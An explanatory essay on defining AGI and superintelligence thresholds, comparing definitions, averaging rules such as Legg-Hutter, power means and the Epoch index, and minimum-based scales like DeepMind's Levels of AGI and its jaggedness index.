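# Defining superintelligence: should the threshold follow an AI system's overall ability or its weakest one?

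## What a capability threshold is made of

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI system gets a label or becomes subject to a rule. Three labels dominate the discussion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as able as a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. All three are awkward to apply to the AI systems of 2026, which beat every human at some things and trail ordinary people at others. Whether such a system counts as superhuman depends on how a definition combines its abilities into one judgment, and existing definitions do this in quite different ways.

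### The main definitions

The oldest definition still in use comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes this condition along with the rest.

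Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on designing machines. A machine that was superb at this but terrible at writing poetry would not meet the definition, yet it could still start the explosion. Much of the later disagreement about thresholds comes from this difference between the abilities the definition requires and the ability that would cause an explosion.

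Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized the word "superintelligence", defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The hardware could be anything from a single computer to cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community did not qualify, partly because they are not intellects and partly because a single brain outperforms them in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest". This definition replaces "the best human brains" with "humans" and doesn't specify which humans.

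That 2014 wording appears in Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as a contrast. Holden Karnofsky was explaining the priorities of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and for that purpose the size of AI's effect mattered more than its resemblance to a human mind. Transformative AI, roughly, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since this leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which a system meets in any of three ways:

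- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system can qualify "despite lacking many abilities humans have". One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that speeds up a few important sciences but is limited in other areas.

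The definition by effect also has problems. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the changes that consulting firms were then calling transformative, and even widespread surveillance, fall far short of Karnofsky's standard. Two of the three routes in the detailed version also describe what a system is capable of, so the definition still depends partly on ability.

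AGI has the least settled meaning of the three. The Wikipedia definition that Karnofsky quoted in 2016 was a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which allows a system to be worse than humans at some tasks. The charter's definition is central to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

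The most demanding recent definition of superintelligence comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration, the paper describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to outperform them reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

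### Five choices

Anyone who defines a capability threshold makes five choices, whether or not they state them: which components to score, which humans to compare the system with, how to combine the scores, where to set the cut-off, and what happens once a system crosses it. A component is a single ability or subsystem with its own score.

| Definition | Components | Human baseline | Rule of combination | Cut-off | What follows |
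|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | The cleverest person at each | Every one must pass | "Far surpass" | An intelligence explosion |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Domains of interest | "Humans" | Virtually every one must pass | "Greatly exceeds" | Nothing in the definition itself |
| Karnofsky, jobs version | Tasks in the jobs of 2016 | Paid workers, at similar cost | Share of jobs or wages | A majority of jobs, or over half of wages | Priority in grantmaking |
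| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Most must pass | "Outperform" | The term AGI was once a trigger in a contract with Microsoft |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of experts, ten years, 2010 technology | Virtually every one must pass | Reliably better, about ten times faster | Nothing; a term for discussion |

The height of the threshold depends on the human baseline. Good's "any man however clever" is a composite, because the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiating, which no living person could do either. Using organisations instead of individuals as the baseline raises the bar again. In 1998 Bostrom refused to call the scientific community superintelligent, and Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform a group the size of an entire specialised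 research field. They set the bar this high because a single ASI might consist of millions of running copies, and a high bar means they don't have to separate individuals from collectives.

People with better tools are more capable, so a human baseline rises as technology improves. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Fixing the technology at 2010 and the time limit at ten years prevents this. Genewein and colleagues also consider a baseline without a date, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They reject this baseline because it could set a much higher threshold and because people might wrongly conclude that humans would then be obsolete.

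The rule for combining components determines compensability, meaning how far strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. Requiring every component to pass allows no compensation, while taking an average allows a great deal. *From AGI to ASI* takes its theoretical grounding from the Legg-Hutter measure, an average of performance over all computable tasks, but its working definition of ASI requires superiority on virtually all tasks. A system with exceptional strengths and one severe weakness could score well on the measure and fail the definition. Genewein and colleagues do not use the measure literally, so the two are loosely connected rather than contradictory, but the difference between them matters for an uneven system.

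"Virtually all" is also a cut-off without a number. Nobody in this literature has said how many failures it allows, or whether failing at learning counts as much as failing at a minor skill such as writing limericks.

### Parts and abilities

"Component" can mean either a subsystem or an ability. A subsystem is a part of the machine, such as its memory store or image reader, while an ability is something the whole system can do, such as arithmetic or running a laboratory. A weak subsystem doesn't necessarily make the system weak at a task. For example, a language model that makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers can write a two-line program, run it and report the right product, even though the model itself is no better at multiplication. The program is a workaround, a way to supply a missing ability from elsewhere. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that current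 language models routinely use other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses.

A weak part can also make a strong one less useful. An excellent memory store adds little if the model rarely looks up the right entry. When no other part can substitute for the weak one, it becomes a bottleneck that limits what the whole system can achieve.

Bostrom and Karnofsky define their terms by what a whole system can do, and Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly allows that system to be a network of computers. Testing the parts separately therefore cannot settle whether a system meets either definition. Evaluators have to test the whole system and decide whether it includes the model alone, the model with its tools, or the model with tools and a human supervisor who catches its mistakes. Each choice gives a different capability profile, which is the list of a system's scores, one for each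 component.

### Jagged profiles

AI researchers call an ability profile "jagged" when its peaks are much higher and its troughs much lower than a person's. O'Toole (2026) traces the word in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and co-authors used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on a field experiment with knowledge workers who used AI. They meant that AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as hard. In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but stumble on very simple ones. His example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied within minutes to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that the word might have come from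 there.

Dell'Acqua and co-authors used "jagged" to warn workers that they could not tell from how hard a task looked whether AI could do it. Karpathy used the word slightly differently, to describe the model itself. By April 2025, Mollick had combined it with "AGI". In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he wrote that the leading models of the day could pass for "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, yet unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to find out where they work well.

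### The argument of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*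 points to his commercial interest in selling GPUs.

Most of the people who disagreed did not dispute what Astra could do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there would surely be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That objection works only if one failure is enough to withhold the label. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, so on this view AGI arrived years ago. Ben Goertzel, an early adopter of the term AGI, found that Astra only did faster what Goertzel could do alone. Joscha Bach, another early adopter, wanted a component that the usual tests leave out, the ability to learn well from far less reading.

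Brockman relied on evidence about particular components, including Astra's skill at operating a computer and its high score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare AI with people. The foundation declined to call Astra AGI, and Walsh pointed out that the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, a small part of the whole. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned another OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans", asking "Which humans? Smarter at what?" and what tools and memory the system may use. Those are the first two of the five choices, plus the question of where the system ends. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

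A different threshold caused much less confusion that week. OpenAI had designated Astra as the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, so it limited access to the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Fried reported. That threshold covers one ability, has a written description and carries a consequence. Astra's performance on fluid intelligence tests, or on tasks an eight-year-old can do, did not affect whether it reached that level.

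### A system to score

An invented system makes the choices easier to compare. Its scores are relative to a top human expert in each component, who gets 1.0.

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 |
| Software | 2.5 |
| Hacking | 2.5 |
| Persuasion | 1.2 |
| Learning from experience | 0.3 |

The scores describe the system's abilities before anyone adds a workaround. It is much better than the best specialists at technical work, slightly better at persuasion, and far worse at learning on the job.

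Small changes to the set-up alter the verdict on the same system. If a typical adult scored 0.25 at learning from experience, the system's 0.3 would become 1.2 relative to that baseline, and the system would pass the one component it now fails. Or if somebody split each of the three technical components into ten sub-fields, with the same score in each, the system would pass 31 components out of 32, which fits "virtually all" much better than four out of five does.

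With the original five components and the expert baseline fixed, four rules are in serious contention:

- **Average.** An aggregate measure folds all components into one score. Here the plain average is 1.9, nearly twice the expert level, and the system is comfortably superhuman.
- **Weakest component.** The score of the whole is its lowest component, also called the floor. Here that is 0.3, and the system is not superhuman at all.
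- **Strongest component.** The peak is 3, in mathematics. For safety purposes the relevant peak is a dangerous one, and the rule becomes a single-capability threshold, which a system crosses when one named ability reaches a set level, whatever the others are. With the line for hacking at 2.0, this system is over it.
- **Measured outcome.** This rule sets the profile aside and looks at what happens when people use the system: how much paid work it takes over, say, or how much faster a research field moves. The five scores do not determine the answer. If most jobs require months of learning on site, the 0.3 could hold the system to a minor role, and if its users can break the work into short, self-contained tasks, the same 0.3 might hardly show.

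## Averaging across abilities

The invented system scores 1.9 on a plain average because its technical strengths outweigh its score of 0.3 for learning from experience. Anyone building an average must decide how much each component counts and how far a high score can offset a low one. AI researchers have made these choices very differently, with approaches ranging from a formula that covers every computable task to a list of ten abilities taken from human intelligence tests.

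### The Legg-Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes the most general average. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, someone keeps tossing two coins, and the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice a strong bias and change its guess.

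The formal measure adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

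There are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally, so the average has to weight them. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Agents that reason this way do better on average under these weights.

The measure gives a specialist such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher, since almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture.

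The weights also limit how much a weakness can lower an agent's score. An agent that fails in one group of environments loses at most that group's total weight, however much people care about those tasks. Slow learning would probably lower the score a lot, though, because an agent usually has to learn from experience what earns reward. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is itself a learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues therefore argue that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture together with its training algorithm, rather than with a finished model.

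Nobody can use the formula to decide whether a particular model is superhuman, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the formula a purely theoretical definition and develops an approximation for testing real agents. The weights are also a problem because, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less. Almost all environments are more complex than that.

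An environment's weight also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But K is in the exponent here, so a 20-bit change alters the weight by a factor of about a million. For this reason, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter had co-created, is "entirely subjective".

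### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes an average that people can calculate. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. The abilities it averages come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing about a century of human test results to see which abilities correlate. Each of ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

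The results below are from 2025 and cover two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
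| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 58% in the first version of the paper. Newer models had no official scores as of August 2026, when the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore weak evidence of how capable the models of late 2026 are.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to encourage breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% of the score and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80%, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 51%. The weights within each ability are more debatable. Speech recognition is worth 4 points and planning only 1, which is strange if the concern is what an AI might do by itself. Graders also award the points by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two graders can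 reach different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could have a total score of 90% while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. They say such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limits what it can do, and they recommend publishing the whole capability profile along with the total. They also caution that strengths can hide weaknesses, as when a model makes up for poor memory by keeping a very long text in view.

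Their average differs from the plain average of the invented system by capping each ability at 10 points, so mathematics far beyond any human's earns no more than mathematics at the level of a well-educated adult. Capping the invented system's scores at 1.0 in the same way leaves four components at 1.0 and one at 0.3, for an average of 0.86. The system is now below the human baseline, even though the rule is still an average. With the cap, a strong ability can still make up for a weak one below the AGI threshold, but a system can reach the threshold of 100% only with full marks in every ability.

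### From the average to the minimum

Between the plain average and the weakest component there is a continuous range of rules. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses this range to criticise the ten-ability score. Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, objects to its compensability: a system can appear general while completely failing at something essential. The formula, called the power mean or generalised mean, is

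M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n components and p sets the degree of compensability. Economists use the same formula to describe how a firm combines its inputs. Four values of p give familiar rules:

- With p = 1, the result is the arithmetic mean, or plain average. A gain of one point in any component makes up for a loss of one point in another.
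- With p = 0, the formula itself would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. Doubling one score makes up for halving another.
- With p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for every component. Low scores dominate because 1/s is large when s is small.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, and no compensation remains.

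The next table applies these rules to the invented system's scores of 3, 2.5, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.3. The last two columns show the effect of doubling its score in either mathematics or learning from experience.

| Rule | Original | Mathematics doubled | Learning doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.90 | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| Geometric mean | 1.47 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
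| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The original system is superhuman under the first two rules but not under the other two. The result changes at a p of about −0.88, a value with no special meaning. The choice of rule also affects which improvement raises the average more. Under the arithmetic mean, doubling the mathematics score adds ten times as much as doubling the learning score, while under the harmonic mean the learning score matters far more. A developer who wanted to announce a superhuman system would spend the research budget differently depending on the rule.

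### Testing Fourati's measure

Choosing a single p is hard to justify, so Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The invented system scores about 1.45 on this measure and passes. The measure changes scores much more for the models in the ten-ability study, where GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. Fourati concludes that plain averages overstate progress and that the lower figures better indicate general intelligence.

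Much of the drop, however, comes from how the calculation handles a zero. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor value of one in a million. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. It would be about 39% with a floor of 1%, and about 10% with a floor of one in 100 million. Fourati's overall measure would rise from 24% to about 36% with the 1% floor. The published scores are in whole points out of ten, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories could mean one millionth of the human level or one hundredth.

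Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose score for long-term memory storage rises from 0 to 30% while its other scores stay the same. The geometric mean climbs from 16% to about 55%, but more than half of that gain comes from the first percentage point of memory. A model with 1% of a person's memory seems unlikely to be so much more generally capable than a model with none.

As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to the 6% it scored on another difficult reasoning test. These matches are weak evidence because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the questions, and a harder or easier set would have matched a different measure.

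Fourati's method works better on profiles without zeros. Fourati also applies it to the scores that Google DeepMind reported in late 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and three other models on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% on Fourati's measure, not far below its plain average of 72%, and it leads under both rules. The choice of rule does change the order of two closely matched models. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 57%) but a lower geometric mean (40% against 42%), because it did very badly on one test of understanding computer screens.

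The result of a low-compensability rule also depends on how finely evaluators divide the abilities. Each of the ten scores in the Hendrycks study is a total of scores for narrower skills. When Fourati takes geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's auditory processing score falls from 60% to nearly zero despite a perfect score in speech recognition, partly because the model scored zero for rhythm and musical judgment. Anyone who uses such a rule needs a good argument that each skill on the list is essential, which is difficult to make for rhythm.

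### One score from many benchmarks

Another way to get a single number is to infer it from the pattern of test results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so that they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, since early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI, the research group where most of the team works, uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

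The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known results, and sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

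Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145. A model with an index score of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates those two models more clearly, but WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range of abilities.

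Unlike the ten-ability score, the index covers models from 2026. Epoch AI's trend data put Gemini 3 Pro at 153 in November 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro at 162 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. These numbers allow comparisons between models but do not show whether any is superhuman, and Epoch AI calls absolute index values meaningless. A threshold based on the index would need a human score on the same scale, but that scale would describe people's abilities poorly. Many people can solve simple visual puzzles that a strong model fails but would have to guess at specialist science questions that the model answers easily.

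The index also cannot detect a weakness that no benchmark covers. If none of the tests requires a model to remember last month's work, a model that cannot do so loses no points. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of the differences between abilities that the general score omits.

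Sources disagree even about what a point on the index means. According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The objection is stronger for power means, because the calculation treats the invented system's 3 in mathematics as exactly three times expert ability, and it is unclear what anyone could measure to confirm that.

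### When abilities rise together

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. They used one because it was simplest, and it fits surprisingly well. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 one at almost everything.

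Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after allowing for this shared factor. The weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models accounts for about half of it, and every benchmark has a positive weight. A second, much weaker pattern combines strength at agentic tasks, where a model acts on a computer over many steps, with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models of the time fitted it.

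The essay offers two explanations for the shared factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. If a system lags in one ability, general progress would raise that ability in a deep world, but developers would have to work on it specifically in a contingent one.

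Correlation makes the choice of rule less important for ranking models. Suppose a new model scores 20% higher than the invented system on every component. Its arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all rise by 20%, to 2.28, 1.76 and 1.13, and its minimum rises to 0.36. The new model ranks higher under every rule, but the rules still give different results on whether it is superhuman, because correlation across models does not make any one model's abilities even. A model can lead all its rivals at learning from experience and still be much worse at it than a person. High correlations therefore support using an average to track progress, but they are a much weaker reason to use one as a threshold.

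### The case for averages

The clearest advantage of averages over the minimum is that they track progress better. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so the minimum would have shown no progress between 2023 and 2025. During that time, models learned to understand speech, and their mathematics score rose from 4 points to 10. Fourati accepts this point and rejects the pure minimum as impractical, because it changes only when the weakest ability does.

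Averages are also more stable than minimums. If an evaluator misjudges the invented system's learning score by 0.1, the plain average changes by 0.02 and the minimum by 0.1. Combining many tests can also make predictions more accurate. Ho and colleagues compared their combined capability scores with AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

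That steadiness makes forecasts possible. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 of their units a year, or roughly 13 points on the current index. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top score rose by 12.5 points, or about 15 a year, so the trend had continued, perhaps slightly faster. Predictions about actual work based on this trend are much less precise. Extending it to October 2028 gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from under 3 weeks to 30.

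A forecast can also use an average as its target. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) considers when a company might release a model that scores above 95% on the ten-ability test. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the test, gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott reached these estimates by examining the missing abilities one at a time. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of them but thought continual learning would need a breakthrough. A model with no long-term memory storage cannot score more than 90%, so the average could not pass 95% until developers had at least partly solved its weakest component.

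## Requiring every ability to pass

The weakest-component measure leaves no room for a weak component, whereas an average with a high cut-off leaves a little. The invented system's score stays at 0.3, its lowest component score, however good its mathematics becomes. Defenders of the rule mostly point to the word "general" in AGI. They argue that a system that fails at something nearly everyone can do isn't general, however well it does other things.

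Shane Legg, who co-created the Legg-Hutter average and co-founded Google DeepMind, now proposes a test of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The system first has to pass tests of all those tasks. It then qualifies if teams of people with full access to the system spend months looking for weak points and find none. Legg puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. "Full AGI", which also covers exceptional work such as developing new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

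In a podcast interview covered by The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, pointed out that a Gemini model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still made avoidable mistakes in high-school mathematics. He thinks an average person should not find a "trivial flaw" so easily. The essay *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* sets the strictest condition, which is that AGI arrives when people can no longer identify any way in which AI is less capable than humans.

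The result depends heavily on how hard people look for weaknesses. A member of the public testing a system for an afternoon will miss weaknesses that Legg's teams would find over months, so the same system could satisfy Hassabis but fail Legg's test.

### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, contains the best-known scale built on minimum performance. The scale rates systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do that well).

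| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator Imagen | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
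| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None; this would be superintelligence |

Above level 1, the human baseline consists only of adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English.

Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as the minimum it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at some of them. In September 2023, the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The researchers therefore rated them as Emerging AGI.

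The system's overall score under this rule depends on how many components count as "most". The invented system scores 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3, where 1.0 is the level of a top human expert. If "most" means three of the five components, its overall score is 2.5. If it means four, the score is 1.2. Either way, the system beats every human on most components and would be a superintelligence. If all five have to count, the score drops to 0.3, somewhere near the bottom of the scale.

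Levels of AGI also has something close to a must-pass list. It treats physical skills as optional but calls certain metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help, "key prerequisites" for generality. The invented system's one weakness, learning from experience, falls among these prerequisites, so the system could miss out on the label even under a generous reading of "most".

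*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised another part of the scheme in 2025, its classification of every system as either narrow or general. They instead proposed five degrees of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Only the highest degree requires mastery of all human cognitive tasks, so one weakness would keep a system from that degree without making it narrow.

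### The floor and the jaggedness index

In January 2026 another DeepMind team, again led by Meredith Ringel Morris, described the levels without the word "most". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that the floor of general capability determines a system's level of AGI, and elsewhere in the paper they equated AGI with a floor "across all skills". They presented this as a reading of the older scale, but taken literally it is stricter because it removes the exceptions that "most" allowed.

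A floor gives no information about the peaks above it. Two systems with the same floor can differ enormously in what they can do, so the 2026 paper adds a jaggedness index, which evaluators calculate in three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average.
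2. Replace any z above 3 with 3, and any z below −3 with −3, so that one wildly superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest.
3. Take the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √((1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

Here z̄ is the average of the z-scores. J is zero when the model has the same z-score on every task, so even a system far below the human average counts as perfectly smooth if it is equally far below on every task. Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Gemini models and two benchmarks.

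| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2025), z | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), z | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores. It fell because the lower score rose by 1.49 and the higher score by only 0.30. On the visual puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at about the 16th percentile of people, and its successor at about the 68th.

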